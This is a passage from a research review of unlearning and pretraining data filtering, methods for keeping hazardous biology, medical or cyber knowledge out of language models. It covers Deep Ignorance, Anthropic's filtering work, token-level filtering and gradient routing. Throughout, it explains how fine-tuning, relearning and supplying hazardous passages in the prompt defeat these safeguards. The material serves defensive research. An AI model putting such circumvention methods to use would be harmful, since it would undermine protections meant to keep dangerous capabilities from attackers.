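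Deeb and Roger set a stricter standard. An unlearning method has removed a learned fact, such as the World Health Organization's founding in 1948, only if the final weights would look no different had the true date been 1949. Formally, the standard requires I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where Y is the answer, θ is the original weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much you can learn about one quantity from another.

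Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so they devised a relearning test. They chose facts that are almost no help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and applied unlearning to all of them. Then they retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. The retraining could not teach the model the remaining facts, so if it could now answer questions about them, the knowledge must still have been in its weights.

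The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing. The experiments covered the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU subjects, and a version of WMDP with fewer overlapping questions. Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, at strengths that lowered the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. They presented the facts as plain text for unlearning, then retrained and tested the model with multiple-choice questions.

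After retraining, every unlearned model scored at least 88% as high on the held-out facts as the original model did after the same retraining. This ratio somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back, because guessing also earns points. For example, if the original model scored 70%, an unlearned model at the 88% ratio would score about 62%. If guessing alone scores 25%, the unlearned model's lead over guessing would be about 81% of the original model's.

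Deeb and Roger also checked that the retraining was not teaching the answers. They invented people with random birthdays and retrained a model that had never seen any of them. It scored at most 31.2% on the held-out birthdays. Two unlearning methods, gradient difference and training on wrong answers, worked much better when a model had first learned the birthdays through fine-tuning, with recovery rates below 35%. Tests that use newly taught facts may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

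The test works for separate facts but not for a skill such as programming, where learning one part helps with the rest. It could also miss knowledge if an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network. The main experiments left out maximum entropy and circuit breaking, so the 88% figure does not apply to those methods.

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning a model treated with RMU on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous abilities. The examples could not have taught the model the missing subject, so this is strong evidence that the knowledge was still there. The LessWrong post *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* offers a possible reason. According to Barez and colleagues' summary, much of RMU's effect comes from noise that the model adds to its activations when it detects hazardous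 text.

Some knowledge may come out even without retraining. *Leak@k* (2025) reports that unlearned models still reveal knowledge they were meant to forget when they generate text by sampling from the likely next tokens. A test that checks only one answer per question could miss this.

Several newer methods aim to make unlearning last. According to the survey, standard training can leave a model in a state where unlearning is easy to reverse, so one approach looks for weights where small changes do not undo it. Adversarial training attacks the model during unlearning so that the removed knowledge is harder to restore, but Barez and colleagues describe it as less efficient. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that earlier methods, including the one that looks for more stable weights, mostly change the dominant patterns in a model's activations, and that relearning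 easily reverses these changes. The method it proposes, MCU, also changes minor patterns, and those changes largely survived the attacks in the paper's tests.

Such claims have often failed under harder testing. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning. With a wide enough search over training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods, including some claimed to be robust, and found that none could prevent relearning once the attacker had tried enough learning rates. In that test, the attacker trained the model on some WMDP biology questions and scored it on others. The model may have learned some biology during this training, so the result is better evidence of what an attacker can achieve than of what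 was left in the weights. The paper also predates MCU.

### The case for acting after training

These methods take much less computation than training a new model. Deeb and Roger consider it impractical to filter the pretraining data and run pretraining again. RMU updates only three layers, and *Composable Interventions for Language Models* uses only 250 batches of training for Llama-3 8B.

A developer can also respond to a newly discovered hazard by adding a rule and retraining a classifier, or by unlearning another subject. A filter on training data cannot change a model that already exists. Li and colleagues add that a company can apply unlearning after a customer has fine-tuned a model, to deal with knowledge that was not in the original training data.

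Classifiers can also take context into account. A filter on training data makes one decision about a document for every future user, whereas an exchange classifier can judge the same information differently in different conversations. It can also block an answer based on material the user pasted into the prompt, which filtering the training data would not prevent. Circuit breaking may help here too, because it targets harmful output regardless of the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tried it on models trained with filtered data.

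Suppressing knowledge may sometimes be enough because, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge, safety may only require making the knowledge hard enough to reach. This is most plausible for a closed model, because anyone with a model's weights can run it without the classifiers and retrain it as Deeb and Roger did.

### Specifying what to remove

All of these methods depend on a good description of the hazard. Barez and colleagues, in a paper that analyses open problems and reports no new experiments, argue that the hazard gets harder to describe as it becomes less like a piece of text. Removing the effect of particular documents is relatively easy. Removing general knowledge that many documents teach is harder, and harder still if that knowledge is dangerous only in some contexts. The hardest target is an ability that arises from several harmless ones, because no particular training examples account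 for it.

Dual-use knowledge is a problem even if the developer can describe it exactly. A security professional may need detailed information about software flaws that an attacker could use to cause harm. Ordinary unlearning changes the model for both of them, unless the developer also controls who can use which version.

Removing such knowledge can also weaken a model's own safeguards. Barez and colleagues suggest that a model without a detailed understanding of security flaws might fail to recognise and avoid similar flaws elsewhere. They also warn that a model that has lost one way of making a harmful substance might suggest another that is harder to detect. Both are plausible, but the paper does not measure how often they happen.

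Barez and colleagues expect developers to revise their descriptions of a harmful ability repeatedly as people find new ways for it to appear. They compare this to reinforcement learning, where a system may exploit a gap in its stated goal and the designers have to rewrite it. Developers revise a blocklist after someone notices what the previous version missed.

Repeated revision also has a drawback, because each round of unlearning starts from a model that earlier rounds have damaged. Barez and colleagues ask whether developers should collect several unlearning requests and carry them out together. That might reduce the damage, but each newly discovered hazard would stay in the model until the next round.

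## Removing hazardous documents before training

Data filtering applies a blocklist before a model is trained. If the filter removes enough of the hazardous text, and the model cannot learn the same things from the remaining text, the finished model has no hidden knowledge for an attacker to recover. Testing this is expensive because each version of a filter requires training a new model from scratch.

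*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, is one of the most detailed public tests of this approach. It appeared in August 2025 and at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The team came mainly from AISI and the non-profit research group EleutherAI. Their contract for the computing time to train the models was worth $476,000.

### Building the filter

The team needed a description of the hazard that they could apply to more than 400 million documents, so they used a list of terms. They started with the WMDP developers' collection of biology papers containing proxy knowledge and a second collection of 66,360 general biology papers. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model, read 15,231 of the proxy papers and picked out scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. It then checked whether each term, on its own, was relevant to biological risk. The team dropped terms that were too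 common in the general biology papers, which left 6,178.

Biologists routinely use many of these terms, such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", so the filter flagged a document only if it contained at least two terms from the list. In tests on labelled documents, the list had a recall of about 98%, but roughly half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Its precision was 58% on scientific papers and 44% when the test also included web pages.

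The recall figure is less reassuring than it looks because the papers in the test came from the same collection as the papers that supplied the terms. The list had also already flagged every web page in the test, so the test could not reveal hazardous web pages that contained fewer than two of the terms.

To avoid discarding some of the harmless documents, the team added a second stage. They fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, on 198,184 labelled documents to separate proxy material from everything else. Most of the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but hazardous knowledge on the web might also appear in lectures or news articles, so the team had another model rewrite papers as lectures, articles and exams. The classifier reads a long document in chunks and rejects all of it if any chunk scores above a low threshold, 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1.

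The whole procedure, including labelling the examples and training the classifier, added at most 0.83% to the computation needed to train the model. The increase was small because the word search takes little computation and the classifier processes only the documents that the search flags.

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens were web pages. The last 50 billion, a stage known as annealing, contained more scientific and instructional text. The paper concentrates on two filters:

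- The strong filter discards every document with at least two blocked terms, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents.
- The weak filter does the same in pretraining, but lets the classifier decide in annealing, where it removed 4.96% of the documents.

The filtered models were trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, so the team repeated a small part of the filtered data. Under the weak filter, the team replaced the discarded annealing documents with ones that the word search had flagged but the classifier had approved. This kept the share of scientific text about the same. Everything else was identical, so differences in the models' scores should reflect the change in data.

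### Correcting the benchmark

The team planned to measure hazardous knowledge with the WMDP biology questions, but found a serious flaw in them. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three language models that saw the answers but not the questions scored between 50% and 55%. A model that knew nothing about the subject could therefore score well above chance, which could make a working filter appear to have failed.

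O'Brien and colleagues made two corrected versions of the test. For the first, they removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly without seeing the question, leaving 868 "robust" multiple-choice questions. The unfiltered model scored 73% on the removed questions and 43% on the rest, which suggests that much of its original score came from shortcuts.

The second version, a cloze test, hides the answer options from the model. The tester computes the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjusts for the answer's length, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. Most of the tricks stop working because the model cannot compare the options. The team excluded questions with answers such as "all of the above", which make no sense in this form, leaving 1,076 questions.

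| Model | WMDP biology, robust multiple choice | WMDP biology, cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Classifier used in both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

Filtering lowered the score on the cloze test to about what guessing would give. On the multiple-choice test, it removed only 42% to 50% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. The remaining nine or ten points could come from shortcuts the correction missed or from knowledge the filter missed, and the scores alone don't show how much comes from each.

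The team did rule out another explanation, that filtering had made the models bad at multiple-choice tests by removing too many exam-style documents. They trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 99,000 more multiple-choice documents, after removing any that matched the blocklist. Both models gained about two points on the robust questions, so the gap of nearly ten points between them stayed the same.

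General ability hardly changed. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, so it is poor evidence that filtering improves a model. O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that discarding so much text did so little harm, and concluded that removing too little is probably a more common problem than removing too much. However, their check of harmless biology knowledge used school and college questions and left out virology and medical genetics, which overlap with WMDP. It therefore provides little information about what a specialist in those fields would lose.

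The models were weak for their size, which limits how far the WMDP scores generalise. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the original WMDP biology questions. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a widely used model only slightly larger, scored 72% on those questions. A stronger model might infer more of the missing material from the remaining training data.

The filter also had an unusually good description of its target, because the proxy papers that supplied its blocked terms include papers that WMDP's developers used to write the questions. The experiment therefore tests how well a blocklist removes a hazard that experts have already documented with thousands of examples, and it provides no evidence about hazards that nobody has described.

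### Retraining the filtered models

For their relearning test, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the proxy papers for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. They also tested an unfiltered model protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. Its score returned to the unfiltered level after a small amount of fine-tuning. The filtered models also improved, but still scored below the unfiltered model after all 10,000 steps. In earlier studies of models with at least a billion parameters, the longest fine-tuning run the team found for recovering this kind of knowledge was 3,000 steps.

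They then repeated the fine-tuning with Wikipedia articles instead of biology papers. Circuit breaking failed quickly, much as RMU did after fine-tuning on unrelated examples. The filtered models' scores did not change, which suggests filtering had kept the knowledge out of the weights.

O'Brien and colleagues call the filtered models tamper-resistant, meaning that their scores stay below the unfiltered model's after an attack. They avoid the word "robust" because they expect that enough good training data would eventually teach a filtered model the subject. They hope tamper resistance is enough against attackers who have little data.

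Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens takes little computation. Each of the team's runs took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to fine-tune a model for 100 steps already has the equipment and skill to continue for thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training data may be the greater obstacle. Producing the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and the team suggests that an attacker's dataset might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable help from experts. Dangerous material could be even harder to assemble than the fairly harmless papers the team used.

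That estimate is rough because the WMDP figure includes the cost of test questions, which an attacker would not need. The team also acknowledges that the relationship between the effort of assembling such a dataset and its effectiveness for fine-tuning is not well understood.

In a later study, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute the explanation that filtered models relearn slowly because information is missing. They retested the published models and found that rewriting the weights in a way that takes little compute and leaves a model's answers the same could make the filtered model relearn as fast as the unfiltered one, or faster. Their runs lasted only 293 steps, with three repeats. Even after the change, the filtered model scored 54% on questions outside its training set, against 60% for the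 unfiltered model, although scores varied by several points between runs. The results weaken the claim that missing information alone guarantees slow relearning, but they do not show how the models would compare after 10,000 steps.

Both *Deep Ignorance* filters are blocklists applied to training data. The fine-tuning experiments compare knowledge a model never learned with knowledge it learned and a developer then suppressed. They show the value of never learning something, but do not by themselves favour allowlists. An allowlist would also keep a model from learning the hazardous papers, and that model might be just as slow to learn them during fine-tuning, but no model in the study was trained this way. An allowlist could have a further advantage only for hazardous material the blocklist missed, which the experiments did not test for.

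### Adding false documents

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether teaching a model false information makes it harder to retrain than only leaving out true information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the proxy papers in two ways. One version changed names, numbers and technical terms but kept the text plausible to a non-expert. The other kept the subject of each paragraph but replaced the content with a jumble of school-level cell biology. They mixed these documents into the annealing data of models already trained with the strong filter.

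The false documents slightly slowed relearning on the multiple-choice test. They did not help on the other tests and often raised the models' scores, which is unexpected for false statements. The team suspects that the documents made the models more familiar with biological language, and so better at guessing answers they did not know. They also think that rewriting each paper separately produced many unrelated errors rather than a coherent false belief. An earlier experiment at Anthropic had successfully implanted false beliefs, so the failure may be specific to this way of generating the documents.

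*DETER* (2026) tests another use for the text that a filter would discard. It periodically interrupts pretraining with updates that use this text to try to suppress the hazardous subject, and examines whether this makes the model harder to fine-tune on that subject later. It mainly compares this method with filtering.

### Hazardous information in the prompt

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it if a user or a search tool supplies it. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the proxy papers and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone who had the abstract. They tested each model twice, first "closed-book", with only the question, and then "open-book", with the abstract in the prompt.

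The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book test and nearly as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book one. Filtering had removed the facts but left the ability to read a technical passage and draw an answer from it. Models learn that ability from all kinds of scientific and ordinary text, so a filter aimed at one subject has little effect on it. The open-book test is easier than a real search because it always supplies only the right passage, while a real search would often return poor or contradictory results.

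Adding circuit breaking to filtered models made them resist answering even when the answer was in the prompt. The combination also did better than filtering alone when the prompt contained 16 example questions with answers.

| Attack | Filtering alone | Filtering with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Example questions and answers in the prompt | Better than no defence, but worse than circuit breaking alone | Resists |
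| Fine-tuning on the proxy papers | Stays below the unfiltered model for 10,000 steps | About the same, perhaps slightly better |
| A passage containing the answer | Answers nearly as well as the unfiltered model | Resists |
| Fine-tuning, followed by a passage containing the answer | Fails | Fails |

None of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with open-book access. Fine-tuning can undo circuit breaking, which leaves a filtered model that can still use hazardous information in its prompt. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can both fine-tune it and supply that information, so filtering and circuit breaking would work better together on a closed model.

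The same weakness could help the developer of a closed model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to a database of dual-use knowledge only when it is working for a trusted user, such as a vaccine researcher. Controlling access to a database is easier than controlling what a single model reveals to different people.

In 2025, the team played down the danger of open-book attacks, arguing that a person with a search tool could read the results without a model's help. O'Brien (2026), the study's lead author, wrote on the forum LessWrong that this reasoning relied too much on the chatbots of the time. He notes that he can program but still gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. By the same logic, a person who has found the right documents might gain a great deal from a model that can carry out the work described in them.

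O'Brien now thinks his paper may have painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering and should have put more emphasis on its failure against people who have the model's weights. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time but to stop working as models become more capable. He urges open-weight developers to invest in methods that also stop a model from reasoning about the subject when someone supplies the information. He considers developing such methods an unsolved scientific problem, not a matter of scaling up known ones.

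### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic ran a similar experiment at about the same time, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared several ways of scoring documents for harm:

- A list of names that call for caution, with a score based on how densely they occur in a document. This was the cheapest method.
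- FastText, a simple classifier that learns from single words and pairs of adjacent words.
- A comparison of two language models, one of them specialised in hazardous text. If the specialised model finds a document much easier to predict than the ordinary model does, the document is probably hazardous.
- A small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, with a prompt containing written rules about what counts as harmful.

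The team had no labelled documents for comparing the methods, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions to produce harmless examples, and a version of it that did not refuse answered WMDP questions to produce harmful ones. They rated each method by its F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R) and reaches 1 only when both are perfect. The large prompted model scored 0.96 and the small fine-tuned one 0.94. Running the large model over all the training data would have cost too much, so the team used the small one, both alone and with either the list of names or a second check by the large model.

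The model trained on data filtered with the large model's second check did slightly better on the hazardous questions than a model trained with no filter, even though the check was expected to make the filter more accurate. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the generated documents on which the large model had done well. They also suggest that harm is too subtle to define in short instructions, and that a classifier learns it better from examples. Adding the list of names did not consistently help. A high score on test documents therefore did not reliably predict how a filter would perform on real training data, and the developer could measure that performance only by training another model.

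With the small classifier alone, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. The team reports this as a 33% reduction, because they measure it against the 25% that guessing would give:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 33%

Scores on general knowledge, science, code and prose did not drop significantly. Mathematics scores were noisier, rising at some filter settings and falling at others. Natural science scores fell most when the team made the filter too aggressive, as expected for a subject close to the hazardous material the filter targets.

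The 33% reduction is small in absolute terms, since the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing and the filtered model kept two-thirds of that lead. Chen and colleagues used the original WMDP questions, so some of the remaining lead may come from the shortcut of picking the longest answer. They did not fine-tune their models on hazardous text, so the experiment is evidence that a blocklist can keep some knowledge out, but not that the effect lasts. O'Brien welcomed the agreement between the two studies but noted that both were hard to reconcile with OpenAI's negative results on filtering.

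Anthropic has since described filtering as "a blunt instrument" that yields one model with one fixed set of capabilities. Like unlearning, it takes dual-use knowledge away from legitimate experts as well. Filtering whole documents can also remove a long, mostly harmless text because of one hazardous paragraph. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tries to reduce this loss by filtering individual tokens.

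### What developers disclose

By the summer of 2025, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all published documents that mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data. OpenAI gave one of the more specific descriptions in the model card for its open-weight models. According to the card, as quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI filtered the data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing an existing filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material.

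O'Brien and colleagues reviewed these disclosures and found that none gave precise details of what data the developer had removed, how much it had removed, how it had chosen the data, or how it had judged the result. Without a comparison of filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model, an outsider cannot tell whether a low score on hazardous questions is due to the filter, to refusal training or to a weak model. Anthropic's experiment includes such a comparison, but for research models that the team describes only as medium-sized.

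Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune that companies avoid revealing pretraining details for competitive reasons and because they worry about copyright claims. Safety is also a reason for some secrecy. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents their filter removed because an attacker would need such a collection for fine-tuning. But a developer could publish the share of documents removed and the scores with and without the filter while keeping the documents private.

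When Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed cybersecurity data from the model's training text and reinforcement learning environments, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026). The company planned to release the weights by 4 November. In Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without the safety measures, according to *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (InternetUA, 2026), which relays a Reuters report.

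The share of failed tasks doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but the filtered model still succeeded at four tasks in five and outperformed Moonshot's previous model. Moonshot says it wanted to preserve general programming skill without releasing open weights that would extend the limit of what AI can do in cybersecurity. These abilities are harder to separate than those in *Deep Ignorance*, because finding a flaw in a program requires much of the same knowledge as writing or repairing the program.

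Moonshot's two scores also do not measure how much fine-tuning would close the gap. O'Brien called the reduction "pretty weak" and complained that the headlines had left this out. He worries that companies are treating filtering as a complete solution. Another forum member replied that open-weight developers had said too little about filtering for anyone to know whether this is true.

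## Token-level filtering, label errors and model size

Documents often mix wanted and unwanted material, but a document-level filter can only keep or remove the whole document. In January 2026, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tested a finer blocklist in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, which keeps every document in the training data and removes only the tokens about the unwanted subject. They also trained models of several sizes to see whether filtering works better or worse as models grow.

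The researchers used medicine as a proxy for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to test for dangerous abilities. They tried to preserve neighbouring subjects such as biology. They counted symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology as medicine, but not psychiatry, public health or childcare.

Radford already had evidence that a model may need very little text to learn something. He was the first author of the 2019 paper on GPT-2, an early language model that picked up some basic French from occasional phrases in its English training documents. Medical text is scattered in a similar way. About 77% of the documents in Rathi and Radford's training data contained at least one medical token. Their document-level classifier flagged 18% of the documents, and only half of the tokens in those were medical. Filtering whole documents would therefore discard a lot of harmless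 text and still leave many medical passages in.

### Labelling individual tokens

Training a token-level classifier requires examples with a label on every token, which are much scarcer than labelled documents. Rathi and Radford made their own with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a language model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Because the network can use only a few features at a time, many features each come to respond to one recognisable theme, such as pharmaceutical research. The features active on a token therefore roughly indicate its topic.

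The labelling had four steps:

1. They took a published sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, with about 16,000 features. One language model described what each feature responds to, and another sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. After dropping features with unreliable descriptions, they had 600 medical ones.
2. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it, meaning four standard deviations or more above average.
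3. They extended the label to any neighbouring token on which at least one medical feature was active, and repeated this until nothing changed. The aim was to label all of "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter".
4. Running Gemma over all the training data would have cost too much, so they labelled a sample from 128,000 documents and used it to train a much smaller classifier.

The classifier has to use context, because "virus" may be a medical term or a computer security term, and the clue may come later in the sentence. An ordinary language model uses only the text before a word, so the researchers trained two small models, one reading forwards and one backwards, and fitted a linear probe to the activations of both. The best version scored an F1 of 0.894 on web pages, compared with 0.812 for a probe on ModernBERT-Large, a bigger general-purpose model.

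They then tried two ways of filtering. With loss masking, the model still reads medical tokens as context but is not trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Masking keeps sentences coherent, but the model can still learn something about medical words from seeing them in use. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

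### How to read a compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and measured their loss on medical papers. A difference in loss is hard to interpret on its own, so they converted it into computation. They asked how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same medical loss as the filtered one:

slowdown = compute used by the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss

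These invented figures show how to read it from a loss curve:

| Training compute (operations) | Medical loss, unfiltered | Medical loss, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 4.00 | 4.20 |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.20 | 3.60 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.56 | 3.20 |

The largest filtered model used 10²⁰ operations to reach a loss of 3.20. The unfiltered models reached that loss with 10¹⁸ operations, so the slowdown is 10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁸, or 100. The middle filtered model has a loss of 3.60, which falls between two points on the unfiltered curve, at a little under 10¹⁷ operations. Its slowdown is about 11.

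Among the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the one trained with token removal predicted medical papers about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

The 7,000 figure is uncertain because the researchers must have extended the unfiltered curve to models smaller than any they trained, as the loss of 4.20 in the invented table would also require. They report that their models span about two orders of magnitude in compute, and a factor of 7,000 is nearly four. Both the real filtered models and those in the table got better at medical text with scale. The slowdown grows because the unfiltered models improve faster, not because larger filtered models know less medicine.

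Loss also tends to overstate the effect of token filtering, because the method changes the tokens a model learns to predict. Rathi and Radford therefore gave their largest models multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. The models trained with token filtering scored near chance on both. Document filtering also brought scores close to chance, so the two methods differed far less on the exams than in loss. Token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology and had no noticeable effect in other subjects.

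Written answers to common health questions showed a clearer difference. A language model judged the token-filtered models' answers correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's, while document filtering reduced correctness less. One token-filtered model, asked how to tell a cold from Covid, answered that a cold involves temperatures below 0°C.

In the relearning test, the researchers fine-tuned each model on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, until its loss matched the unfiltered model's. At the largest size, the model with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as a model treated with RMU, which disrupts activations on the unwanted subject. The model with loss masking needed 3 times as many as the RMU model, and the one with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many. The RMU model started with a loss about three times as high as the token-removal model's,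 but most of that difference disappeared within a few steps.

Rathi and Radford also found that filtering has to start early. When they left the first 40% of training unfiltered, the slowdown was about ten times smaller.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A developer may still want a filtered model to refuse questions on the missing subject, since a confused answer can also cause harm. Earlier studies suggested this might be difficult, because models that had seen less toxic text were worse at recognising it and harder to train to respond properly.

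Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions and answer everyday requests. On new health questions, the model with token removal refused about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it did not refuse notably more everyday requests. Only removal had this benefit, since the model with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model, and the document-filtered model refused everyday requests nearly as often as health questions.

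They suggest that refusal is easy to learn here because the model only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic text is different because it mostly uses ordinary words. In another test, token-filtered models could distinguish medicine from other subjects but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to make it answer questions on one branch of medicine and refuse those on another.

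### Label errors and low thresholds

Even the best token classifier disagreed with the sparse autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens, and some of those labels were wrong. To measure the effect of errors, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's decisions before filtering. If a classifier is right 89% of the time, flipping 5% of its decisions raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. Small increases like this made filtering much less effective. Additional errors did less further damage because the filter had already lost most of its effect.

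A developer with a weak classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold at which it flags a token. Suppose a collection has 1,000,000 tokens, of which 100,000 are medical:

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Medical tokens left in | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Other tokens left in | 855,000 | 450,000 |
| Recall | 80% | 99% |
| Precision | 64% | 18% |

The lower threshold leaves a twentieth as much medical text and about half as much other text. Losing that much ordinary text would make a small model less capable. A larger model learns more from each example, so it may acquire most of the desired abilities from the remaining half.

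The experiments partly support this. In models of up to 521 million parameters, more aggressive filtering combined high medical loss with low loss elsewhere, provided the model was large enough. At any given size, it also made the model worse at everything else, so a developer who lowers the threshold needs a bigger model to compensate. However, the researchers varied the threshold only for their best classifier. It is reasonable to infer that the same remedy would work for a bad classifier, but they did not test this directly.

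As the threshold falls, the blocklist starts to behave like an allowlist, but only for text near the subject the developer named. At a high threshold, the filter removes only clearly medical text. At a very low one, it also removes doubtful text, so the model trains only on text that the classifier confidently rates as non-medical. Because the classifier scores text only for medical content, a page about a completely different hazard would probably receive a low score and pass.

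Good labels may also be hard to get for subjects less well covered than medicine, because a sparse autoencoder might have too few relevant features for them. Rathi and Radford found that they could train a token classifier on labels for whole sentences or documents with only a small loss in quality. When a very weak classifier supplied the labels, a stronger token classifier trained on them made fewer mistakes than its teacher, while a stronger document classifier did worse than its teacher.

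The developer wants to remove text that makes a model better at medicine. Even with perfect labels, the classifier could miss some of that text, because it finds only text about medicine and some of what the developer wants to remove may be about other subjects.

### Confining a subject to removable parameters

Another response to missed labels is to train the model on the unwanted text but control which part of the network learns from it. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of this kind. The developer reserves part of the network and lets text labelled as unwanted change only the weights in that part, whereas in ordinary training every example can change every weight. After training, the developer deletes the reserved part.

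This can work even when many labels are missing, because of an effect the team calls absorption. Once the reserved part has learned to predict the labelled text, it is also active on similar unlabelled text. It already predicts much of that text well, so little error is left for the rest of the network to learn from. In one test, the team routed only the token "California" to a single position in the activations, but that position also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

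To compare gradient routing with filtering, Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned from those that mentioned forests or trees. Gradient routing removed more than filtering did when some of those stories were unlabeled, but filtering held up best against retraining when all of them were labeled. Gradient routing also made the model worse at the other stories, especially as more text was routed.

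Shilov and colleagues reduced this damage with a stricter version. Text labelled as unwanted updates only the reserved parameters. Training switches those parameters off on text labelled as wanted, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabelled text trains the whole model normally. In their Wikipedia experiment, they reserved 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer.

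They trained models on English and Spanish stories, tried to remove the Spanish, and measured how much knowledge of it had escaped into the rest of the network. In one run, they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the part of the network reserved for Spanish, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. With data filtering, all the unlabelled text would have had its usual effect. The share that escaped fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though all of them are tiny by current standards.

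On Wikipedia, the method removed more biology than the team's strict filter and kept more of medicine and other neighbouring subjects, which that filter also discarded. Relearning biology took 92 million tokens after either one, 85 million after a filter that discarded only biology, and 13 million after RMU. The method needed about 5% or 6% more compute than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

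*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the idea to larger models and several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small removable module for each subject. The team trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When every document was labelled, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data. The team then removed half of the labels. On the subjects it was meant to lack, the filtered model performed as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training, while the GRAM model matched one that had completed 60%.

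All three methods are blocklists, because they let the model train on unlabelled text. Absorption extends the list to text that resembles the labelled examples, so careless labelling does less harm. But nothing in the mechanism would move knowledge of an unrelated hazard into the removable part.

### Filtering on larger models

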